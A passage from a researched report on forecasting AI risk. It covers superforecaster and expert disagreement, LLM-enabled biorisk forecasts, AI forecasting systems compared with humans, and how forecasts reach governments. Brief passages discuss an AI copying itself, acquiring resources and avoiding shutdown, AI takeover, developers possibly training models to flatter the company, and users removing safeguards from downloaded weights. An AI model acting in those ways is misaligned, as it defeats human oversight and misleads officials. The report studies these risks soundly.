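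In the XPT, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the top fifth at this task put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

Participants who gave low estimates of the risk were better at predicting others' forecasts, but this may not mean that they understood both sides better. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The pattern within each group could also arise because people tend to assume that others agree with them, and most participants gave low estimates.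 Someone with a low estimate would therefore predict others' forecasts well even if AI were very dangerous. Consistent with this, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated other people's forecasts.

### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

One explanation is that the experts were already worried about AI. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that, in the full results, about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that half of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. Tetlock and colleagues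 add that specialists in any danger have a career incentive to exaggerate it, though experts who raise too many false alarms lose credibility.

The experts could still be right despite this selection effect. People who conclude that a risk is serious are more likely to spend their careers on it, whether or not their reasoning is sound. The participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is.

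The opposite explanation is that superforecasters rely on base rates that don't apply, because none of the technologies humanity has survived so far could make its own plans. Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in the XPT, and people who expect AI to be weak will expect it to do little harm.

Hadshar reports that a survey after the tournament asked superforecasters and experts to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among the superforecasters who responded, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% under that assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived. Superforecasters who now accept that AI is advancing quickly should raise their estimates, but those estimates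 could still be far below the experts'.

### Eight weeks of argument

Four months of discussion in the XPT had changed few minds. Some participants blamed the format, in which they argued through written comments with large teams of mostly anonymous people and could wait more than a week for a reply. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore ran a more intensive discussion in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Neither group was typical of its field. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned experts.

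The participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours. Over the project, the sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

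Rosenberg and colleagues examined four possible reasons for the disagreement:

- *The groups had not engaged properly.* This seems unlikely, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not.
- *They expected different things in the next few years.* This explained little. The best question the participants found would close only about 5% of the gap when it settles in 2030.
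- *They expected different things in the long run.* There was substantial evidence for this. Both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450.
- *They saw the world differently in general.* There was evidence for this too. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

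The best question was whether METR or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. If it didn't happen, which they thought about 99% likely, consistency would require them to lower their estimate only to about 0.09%.

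The two groups' forecasts were much closer for a wider set of harms over a longer period. These harms included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human wellbeing. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause at least one of them in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. One sceptic wrote that policy should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

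### AI and biological weapons

A forecast about one kind of disaster in one year is easier to work with than a forecast about all disasters by 2100. In its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance of such an epidemic in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

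If the risk of such an epidemic is f each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. An annual risk of 0.3% becomes 3% over ten years, and 1.5% becomes 14%.

Tests by the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, years before most participants expected. Taken at face value, the experts' answers implied that the annual risk was now five times their baseline estimate.

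Later forecasters do not seem to have drawn that conclusion. Parry and colleagues surveyed people about the laboratory trial months after o3's result, and the median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the respondents were different and some may not have heard about o3. But the definition was slightly broader, which should have raised the forecast. People may react less to a result than they expect to. Or the first group, who thought the capability was at least five years away, may have assumed that AI could reach it so soon only if it had also become much more powerful in other ways.

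The experts' answers also implied that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. These safeguards included DNA screening, protections against users who trick models, and a requirement that the most advanced models be proprietary, so that nobody outside the company could download them. The last requirement matters because someone with their own copy of a model can remove its protections, and no later law can recall copies people already have.

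### Thresholds that someone can check

The virology test was more useful than any forecast for 2100 because it allowed the institute to tell everyone within months that experts were underestimating the models. If the same experts expect an AI takeover five years later than it happens, nobody will be able to correct them in time.

A measured result can also reduce disagreement when argument does not. After Parry and colleagues told forecasters the results of the laboratory trial, the forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk varied notably less. They had also seen each other's predictions by then, so the trial results can't explain the whole change, but eight weeks of debate about 2100 had reduced disagreement much less.

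An official still has to choose the threshold carefully. In 2025, AI matched expert virologists on a test, yet models from that summer gave novices no measurable help in a laboratory trial. A regulator who saw only the test result would have been more worried than one who saw only the trial result. The trial measured the danger more directly, because it tested what people could do with a model's help, but it is slower and more expensive to repeat.

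Forecasts can help here by showing in advance which results would be alarming. After seeing the first trial, the forecasters expected about 7% of novices with models to succeed if Active Site repeated it in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If half of the novices with models succeeded, the forecasters' median estimate of the probability of a major outbreak would be 1.3%. Even if 25% succeeded with models in the next trial and only 5% without them, a health ministry would learn that models had improved much faster than forecasters expected and that the same forecasters would see about twice the danger.

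Forecasts can also use smaller harms as thresholds. In the XPT, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of eight, but LEAP's experts and superforecasters roughly agreed on the chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

Such thresholds are unlikely to settle the disagreement about the risk of extinction by 2100. The XPT's most and least worried participants gave similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators, so most of those results can't show which group is right. But a government can tie a rule to a threshold, for instance by requiring DNA sellers to screen their customers once a trial shows that models help novices. A forecast of a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 doesn't give the government a date to act or a measurement to monitor.

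## What AI forecasting systems leave for volunteers to do

AI systems now answer many of the same questions as volunteers, and the best of them are about as accurate as the most skilled human forecasters. They are also faster and cheaper than hired forecasters. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. The top 15 prizewinners in an autumn 2025 contest for AI forecasters spent about $1.40 per question, according to Metaculus. Volunteers cost even less, but they only answer questions that interest them. If a health ministry can get an equally accurate forecast from an AI system the same afternoon, volunteers have to be useful in some other way.

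### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster consists of one or more language models and a program that directs them. The program starts with a search, because a language model has no information about events after its training data ends. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which several AI agents search for news, read the results and choose what to search for next. In a live test, the system's Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was 3.6 times as high without search.

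Each agent then reasons about the evidence and gives a probability. Metaculus runs its own bots with a fixed prompt, in which it asks the model how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the question could end in "no" or "yes". It also reminds the model that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

The program combines several of these forecasts into one. Metaculus' bots answer each question five times. In the AIA Forecaster, a supervisor AI agent reads the other agents' reasoning, finds where they disagree and searches for facts that might resolve the disagreements.

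The last step is recalibration, in which a formula fitted to earlier forecasts corrects the system's systematic errors. The usual method, Platt scaling, multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one number and adds another. If the added number is zero, Platt scaling is the same as extremising. Metaculus found that Platt scaling lowered bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

### How the machines compare with people

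Reports that AI "beats human forecasters" can refer to very different groups of forecasters. Metaculus picks its Pro Forecasters from the best on its platform, and a team of ten competes against the bots each season. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with 39 superforecasters who answered its questions in July 2024. The Metaculus Cup is open to ordinary members of the community.

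Metaculus's comparison of bots with the Pros, part of its FutureEval project, is the cleanest because both groups answer the same questions at about the same time and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares the result with the Pros' combined forecast. A negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
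|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figure covers questions from May to August (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear 93.5% of the time, but this doesn't prove that they are equal. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

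ForecastBench uses two kinds of yes-or-no question. A program generates "dataset questions" from records such as share prices and conflict deaths, and "market questions" come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a RAND forecasting platform. The score is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so answering 50% every time gives 50 and perfect foresight gives 100.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Cassi AI were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. Cassi's was also the first named AI system to rank above that median on market questions. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives later overall scores that put the best AI systems (68.8) level with superforecasters (68.9) and well ahead of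 ordinary people (62.8).

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, had been objecting since the winter to how people reported such results. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discussed a LEAP survey. In its summary, the institute had called superforecasters the group most "bullish" about AI forecasting, because their median date for AI beating ForecastBench was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment pointed out that many who gave early dates also thought the milestone would mean little. One respondent noted that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck.

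In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* criticised headlines based on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, which suit machines. Four Google DeepMind models had ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but three had fallen below them by mid-April. On market questions, superforecasters still led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8. The criticism was fair, but that lead had disappeared by the end of June.

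Good Judgment's other complaint is still valid. The superforecasters answered once, two years earlier, mostly alone and with little chance to revise. The institute has to adjust statistically for the different questions AI systems answer now, and it accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. But Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also cited Metaculus' statement that the Pros were winning "by a large margin". That statement described the seasons up to mid-2025, and in spring 2026 the margin was 1.25 points.

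### Copying the crowd

Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy human forecasts. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price or community forecast for each market question, and the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those numbers. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that an entrant who submitted these numbers unchanged would score 70.9 on market questions. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than that, and none did better by more than luck across so many tests could explain. Cassi's system (76.6) and the superforecasters (75.6), who had also seen the numbers, came closest to showing that they had improved on them.

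The institute also ran its own simple models with and without the crowd's forecast. Their typical score was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than answering 50% every time. These models had no access to news, so a system with good search would depend on the crowd much less. But volunteers on Metaculus and Manifold produce some of the forecasts that contribute to AI systems' scores. If they stopped forecasting because AI systems had caught up, those systems' forecasts could get worse.

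### The Metaculus Cup and questions about AI

AI systems finished first and second in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won before. In the spring Cup, people took the top two places and a system from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Persistence matters too, which gives software an advantage because it doesn't get bored. Only 54 of the 1,130 people in the spring Cup answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

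The combined forecast is a better measure of the ordinary community's accuracy. In May 2026 Metaculus found that its standard bots, which use a fixed prompt and no elaborate program, were close to that level of accuracy. If volunteers are still more accurate than AI systems, they can't count on staying ahead for much longer.

Questions about AI progress may be an exception, but only because everyone does badly on them. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, shortly before the Navier–Stokes solution, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Leaning towards the status quo is good advice for most questions, but a prompt that recommends it could easily make this underestimation worse.

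### Errors that machines share

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether models from different companies make the same mistakes by giving 568 settled Metaculus questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so averaging the three models' forecasts is about as good as averaging 1.2 independent ones. All three also tended to overestimate the chance of "yes".

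The figure of 0.77 probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because errors on yes-or-no questions tend to be correlated anyway. Two people who answered 50% to everything would have an error correlation of exactly 1, even if they worked independently. Spiro compares 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

The models were also old and had no search, and they may have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as ones whose answers the models had likely seen, although leaving them out hardly changed the correlation. The best model was less accurate than the community, with a Brier score of 0.161 compared with 0.084. Today's systems are much stronger, so their errors may be less alike, or more alike if they all find the same news. Several of the bots in the spring 2026 FutureEval contest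 used the same news service, AskNews.

Spiro then looked for signs that volunteers had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Community forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but no more than would be expected if people were learning the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after the start of February 2023, when few people can have been relying on ChatGPT. It is weak evidence about forecasters in 2026, the best of whom already use AI for research, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

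Volunteers have good reason to use AI models. Metaculus cites a study of 991 people in which an AI assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. But if many volunteers use the same model, their average forecast can become less accurate even as their individual forecasts improve. Suppose that a hundred volunteers start using the same model, and that this cuts their individual squared errors by a quarter but raises the correlation between their errors from 0.25 to 0.5. The squared error of their average then rises by almost half. To avoid this, a platform could ask volunteers for one forecast before they consult a model and another afterward, and keep both forecasts.

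Adding more bots doesn't make up for a lack of independent forecasts. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far below the ten best bots' −0.26, though much of that drop came from including weak bots. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a research survey, notes that a weaker forecaster can improve a group's forecast more than a stronger one if its errors differ from the others'. This is the best argument for keeping volunteers, provided they don't just copy a chatbot's answer.

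Independence matters most when the question is about an AI developer. Suppose an official wants to know whether OpenAI's next model will get a high danger rating, and the forecasting system runs on an OpenAI model. The company would control the product, the rating and the forecaster. It could train its models to give reassuring answers about the company, or the models could learn its optimism from documents it has published. This conflict of interest doesn't prove that the forecasts are biased, but officials can check by asking models from several developers about each company's risks. If each model gave its own developer the lowest risk, officials would have reason to distrust all the models on that subject.

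### Where people may still do better

The clearest evidence of a weakness in AI forecasters comes from conditional questions, such as how likely an epidemic would be if a law passed. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025 and found they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. In November 2026, the experts Alexander spoke to still thought AI was behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than the average smart person, so there is no good reason to assume ordinary volunteers have an advantage. Start-ups such as Mantic and FutureSearch already offer conditional forecasts, and the institute expects better measurements within months.

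The idea that people judge long-range questions better than AI systems do is conjecture. FutureEval's questions resolve within months. ForecastBench has questions that run for up to ten years, but most of its questions that have resolved so far had short deadlines. People haven't shown that they can forecast AI decades ahead either.

Good Judgment argues that people write better forecasting questions than AI systems do. In its trials, the AI systems' questions relied on data that didn't exist, had ambiguous criteria and missed the political context. But Good Judgment gives no figures, and it sells question writing as a service. Questions from Bosse and colleagues' automated system need annulling about half as often as those on Metaculus. Machines may therefore already be good at drafting questions with clear rules, but choosing which questions to ask is a different task. Someone who has followed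 an AI bill through committee may know which missing fact is holding up the decision, though it is only a guess that volunteers choose better questions than a machine would.

Volunteers could also help to settle disputed questions. Bot makers told Metaculus that their systems sometimes mistake an open question for a settled one and give near-certain forecasts. A careful reader could catch this mistake, but these reports don't show that people are better judges of real disputes. Another reason to keep a person involved is that a model that both makes a forecast and later settles the question may misread the criteria the same way each time and earn a good score for a wrong answer.

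AI forecasting systems can now easily replace a volunteer whose only advantage is reading the local language or following an obscure source. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, describes its system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and following Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. But a nurse who sees that colleagues have stopped using an AI tool has information that no search will find until somebody writes it down. Such knowledge should help with questions about the nurse's hospital, though it may not help with national ones.

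People can also check AI systems' output for mistakes. One bot maker traced a loss of 80 points on a single question to a mistake about units, and two-thirds of the prizewinners in the autumn 2025 contest reviewed their bots' output by hand. These people were checking systems they had built themselves, and volunteers may be less thorough. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) studied 78 people in teams of three, some with access to a language model. The accuracy of the teams with a model depended on the people's abilities, not on the model's benchmark results. Only 14 teams had a model, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests that a checker also has to be good at forecasting.

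Forecasting can also benefit the people who do it. Harford cites research by Tetlock and others which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. A ministry that asks its staff to forecast the effects of an AI law may learn more from their arguments than from the final forecast, and it loses that benefit if an AI system does all the forecasting.

### Testing what volunteers add

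An encompassing test could show whether volunteers add anything to machine forecasts, just as it can for expert forecasts. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, comes close to providing the data for such a test in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It published forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems side by side, along with the AI systems' reasoning, and it keeps settled and annulled questions on display so that readers can see the whole record.

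The comparison is less fair than it looks because Mantic's system made its forecasts on 16 June, while the Metaculus numbers come from 11 August, after the community had seen eight more weeks of news. Experts also answered only six of the questions, too few to show which source deserves more weight. A similar comparison on AI policy would need many more questions. Volunteers would also have to say whether they had consulted a model, because otherwise the crowd's good score could be due in part to the model's forecasts.

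## How forecasts reach governments and AI developers

A forecast can affect policy only if it reaches a decision-maker, and publishing it online does not ensure that. Some governments have paid for forecasting platforms or built their own. The European Union has brought forecasts into its rules for AI developers, and ministers receive forecasts through expert reviews.

### Platforms that governments run or use

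The main American platform began as Foretell, the Georgetown University site where Samotsvety became well known. INFER succeeded it in 2022. The University of Maryland ran INFER, with seed funding from Open Philanthropy, until RAND took it over in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Analysts, specialists and members of the public could take part.

Its clients were RAND's researchers and, often through them, US government agencies. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) describes a team studying China's efforts to make its own lithography machines, the tools that print circuits on chips. The team wanted to know how American export controls were shaping China's AI strategy, and it compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's analysts. An unnamed government client asked about China's AI technology, fighting in Syria and the risk of clashes in the South China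 Sea. RAND expected the chip forecasts to "help inform proposed policy actions", but the overview identifies no decision that they changed.

Some forecasting questions were of little use to the government they were meant to help. In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd gave a 9% chance that the United States would introduce new export controls on AI chips, cloud computing or model weights that year. A chip company could use that forecast in its planning, but the officials who write the controls already know more about their own intentions than the crowd does. They need a forecast of how the controls would affect China.

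The crowd was also less active than its totals suggest. On the platform's 2024 leaderboard for *Artificial Intelligence*, 11 of the top 15 forecasters had answered only one question. To address this, RAND picked 50 strong forecasters, assigned them topics each month and hired six of them to work directly with its analysts. The group of 50 consistently beat the wider crowd that year.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed, leaving a read-only archive of 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people. One question still open in December 2025 had a January 2027 deadline, so the platform closed before anyone could score it. Forecasts about AI in the 2030s need an organisation that will still exist to score them, and this project had three hosts in seven seasons.

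Britain built its platform, Cosmic Bazaar, inside government. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to forecast, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date. By early 2023, the platform had 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023). Cosmic Bazaar and INFER then agreed to post identical questions on AI, biofuels and the future of the internet, and to compare the answers. This is a good way to find out whether outsiders know things that officials don't, provided someone scores both groups and publishes the results.

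It is unclear whether Cosmic Bazaar is still running. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which includes the office that ran it, lists "crowd forecasting initiatives" among its current projects but does not name the platform.

A crowd's forecast also has to fit the way British intelligence analysts write for ministers. *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* explains that analysts use terms such as "unlikely" or "probable" instead of a figure like 55%, which readers might take as more precise than the evidence allows. A fixed scale gives each term an approximate numerical meaning, which prevents misunderstandings. However, a crowd's forecast can move by several percentage points without changing the term the minister reads.

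### What European rules ask of developers

Some AI developers now have to make forecasts of their own. The EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter sort serious risks into tiers and estimate, for each risk, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

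The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows the estimate to be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and requires the company to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate "may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". It is unclear whether "produced with other providers" applies to the whole list, which would limit the clause to estimates that AI companies make together, or only to "other estimates", in which case the clause also covers LEAP and Metaculus. Either way, the word "may" leaves a company free to ignore outside forecasts.

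The company includes its estimate in the safety framework it submits to the EU's AI Office. The clause does not require anyone to check the estimate against events, but companies must log every change to their frameworks, with a date and a reason. The AI Office could therefore compare old estimates with what happened and build a record of how well each developer predicts its own progress. Building that record would take time, because the chairs who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

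The AI Office would also need something to compare the estimates with. In a statement published with the chapter, the chairs warned that nobody at the office was responsible for following the frontier of AI development and considering what it meant for the office's work. They recommended a foresight unit of people with a strong technical record. Such a unit could ask the companies and a forecasting community the same questions and look into any large gap between their answers.

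There are few signs yet that the duty has had much effect. METR (2025) published a template for safety frameworks with a section on "estimated timelines to higher tiers", but the template is not any company's policy. Signatories met the AI Office in July 2026 to discuss the safety chapter. CADE's summary, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), reports that they talked about monitoring models after release and about what a company may do if a competitor releases an unsafe system, but it does not mention timeline estimates.

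It is hard to tell whether any developer uses outside forecasters for its framework. Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, has written that the institute's work informed AI companies' policies on making their models more capable, but he says confidentiality prevents him from giving details. Outsiders therefore can't tell which threshold or safeguard changed, or whether the company would have made the change anyway.

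### Expert reviews and early warnings

Official reviews bring forecasts to people who don't use forecasting sites. Bengio and colleagues included forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute in their 2026 assessment, which went to the governments that had commissioned it. But a printed forecast can't be updated when a new model comes out. Sarma and colleagues note that the previous edition, from January 2025, needed two updates by November because AI was advancing too fast for a yearly schedule.

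Sarma and colleagues, in a review for RAND, describe forecasting of general human-level AI as immature. Small teams build the most influential models of when it will arrive, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or check the code for errors. Forecasters also lack continuous information about what the newest systems can do. Sarma and colleagues want outside teams to challenge the models' assumptions, as happens in climate science.

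They also think officials should use forecasts mainly to choose which futures to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and planners could treat the early arrival of human-level AI the same way. Britain's Government Office for Science has done something similar. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes its scenarios for 2030, which range from slower progress than expected to a takeoff that transforms the economy. With scenarios, a ministry can plan for a danger without settling whether its chance is 3% or 10%. They help less when the ministry has to divide a budget among five futures, because the right division depends on how likely each one is.

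Small teams of volunteers or professional forecasters can also raise the alarm without waiting for a client. Sentinel, led by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, watches the news for early signs of global catastrophes, including ones involving AI, and publishes regular summaries with its own probabilities. This takes days, while an official review takes months. Because real disasters are rare, most alarms from even a good team will be false. Suppose that one week in 500 contains the first signs of a disaster. A team that spots 90% of those weeks and wrongly raises the alarm in 2% of ordinary ones will raise about 11 alarms in 500 weeks, of which about one will be right. A one-in-twelve chance of disaster justifies a phone call to the health ministry but probably not an emergency law. Officials have to agree in advance on a modest first response, or they will stop listening after repeated false alarms.

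### Whether forecasts change decisions

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that forecasting has achieved very little. Its author, who was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, estimates that funders in effective altruism have put nearly $100 million into forecasting, but sees no clear case in which it led to better decisions. Other causes have results such as hens freed from cages or lives saved from malaria. The author also asks why, if forecasts are so valuable, most of the money goes to platforms and tools instead of to teams that answer important questions.

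In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a practitioner describes having to fight to continue a successful project while tens of millions went into more research and platforms. The practitioner also says that even organisations that champion forecasting struggle to use it for their own decisions. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* called the publicly visible impact per dollar of Metaculus and INFER "underwhelming", but allowed that their private influence might make up for it.

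Rosenberg's reply to the essay accepts much of the criticism. He writes that forecasting research still has many flaws and that it is hard to tailor policy forecasts to officials' needs. But he thinks the critic overlooks work that has to stay private, such as advice to senior US national security officials. The institute has shown its funders the details of this work and had them assess its impact. That is better than no check, but funders are not neutral judges of a project they have already paid for. The critic raised a similar concern about Rosenberg, whose job depends on forecasting being useful.

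The best example that outsiders can examine is a grant programme. Forecasters in the XPT predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, but thought this progress would do little to settle their disagreements about AI's effects. Open Philanthropy later invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its public announcement. Rosenberg says the institute was told that the forecasts had played a role.

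This is good evidence that the forecasts had some influence, since they bore directly on what the funder did next. It doesn't show that the funder would have acted differently without them, because anyone following AI test scores in those years could see that the tests were becoming too easy for AI systems. The funder was also a private foundation that already believed in forecasting, which made it easier to persuade than a finance ministry would be.

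A citation doesn't show that a forecast changed a decision. Suppose that a regulator will restrict a model if the chance of serious misuse is above 5%, and that its staff already believe the chance is 10%. If a crowd forecasts 7%, the regulator may well quote that forecast when it restricts the model, but it would have restricted the model anyway. A forecast of 3% might have changed the decision. The same limitation applies to general claims of influence, such as a comment on *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?* which says that British and American officials and AI companies' safety teams have used forecasting to inform decisions.

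As a simple test of whether forecasts change decisions, officials could write down their intended choice before and after seeing one. A stronger test would give forecasts to some officials at random and withhold them from others. Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform for forecasts of social science results, wrote in the same discussion that she knew of no such trial but was working on one. She also suggested identifying the part of an organisation's spending that forecasts are relevant to, then asking how much they changed it.

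Some projects never aimed to change a decision directly. In the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, someone who worked on the 2025 and 2026 AI Digest surveys said they were meant to establish how fast AI is moving compared with what people expected, and to find out who predicts it well. It would be unfair to judge such surveys by whether policymakers acted on them.

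Officials may have good reasons not to use forecasts meant to guide policy. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger concedes that there is less evidence so far for the usefulness of crowd forecasts than for forecasts in general. He says a policymaker can hardly rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and would find it easier to trust an analyst who can explain the mechanism behind a risk. He contrasts this with a retail sales index he helps produce at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, which his colleagues use because they can see how a model turns known data into the forecast.

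Another reason, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether anything they do would change it. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* reports Karger's view that researchers often start from the academic literature when they should start from policymakers' questions. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) similarly proposes fitting forecasting methods to the structured techniques that intelligence analysts already use.

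### Forecasts that lose their question or change the outcome

When a forecast does reach a minister, it may not include the question that the forecasters answered. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A speechwriter could truthfully say that experts expect AI to match humans by the 2040s, or that they don't expect it to replace human labour this century. By early 2026 the Metaculus forecast for general human-level AI was about 2033, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions.

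Sarma and colleagues describe 2024 exercises in which participants had to respond to the arrival of human-level AI. The participants' policy recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined human-level AI and how much warning they thought they had. An official who quotes a forecast should therefore give the question's wording, its deadline and the date of the forecast along with the number.

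Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, became a target for the industry. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't match that rate. Forecasts of fast AI progress could work the same way by attracting money and talent. Rosenberg mentions that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours bases some of its advice on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

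A warning that prompts action can worsen the forecasters' scores. Suppose a crowd gives a 30% chance of a major AI-enabled attack on hospitals this year. The government pays for better security, the risk falls to 5%, and no attack happens. The crowd gets a Brier score of 0.09, while someone who ignored the danger and said 5% all along gets 0.0025 (lower is better). The crowd ranks below that person even though its forecast may have been more useful. Forecasters could avoid this penalty by answering a conditional question about the risk without government action, but that question would be annulled once the government acted, so they would get no credit for it.

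### Manipulation and inside information

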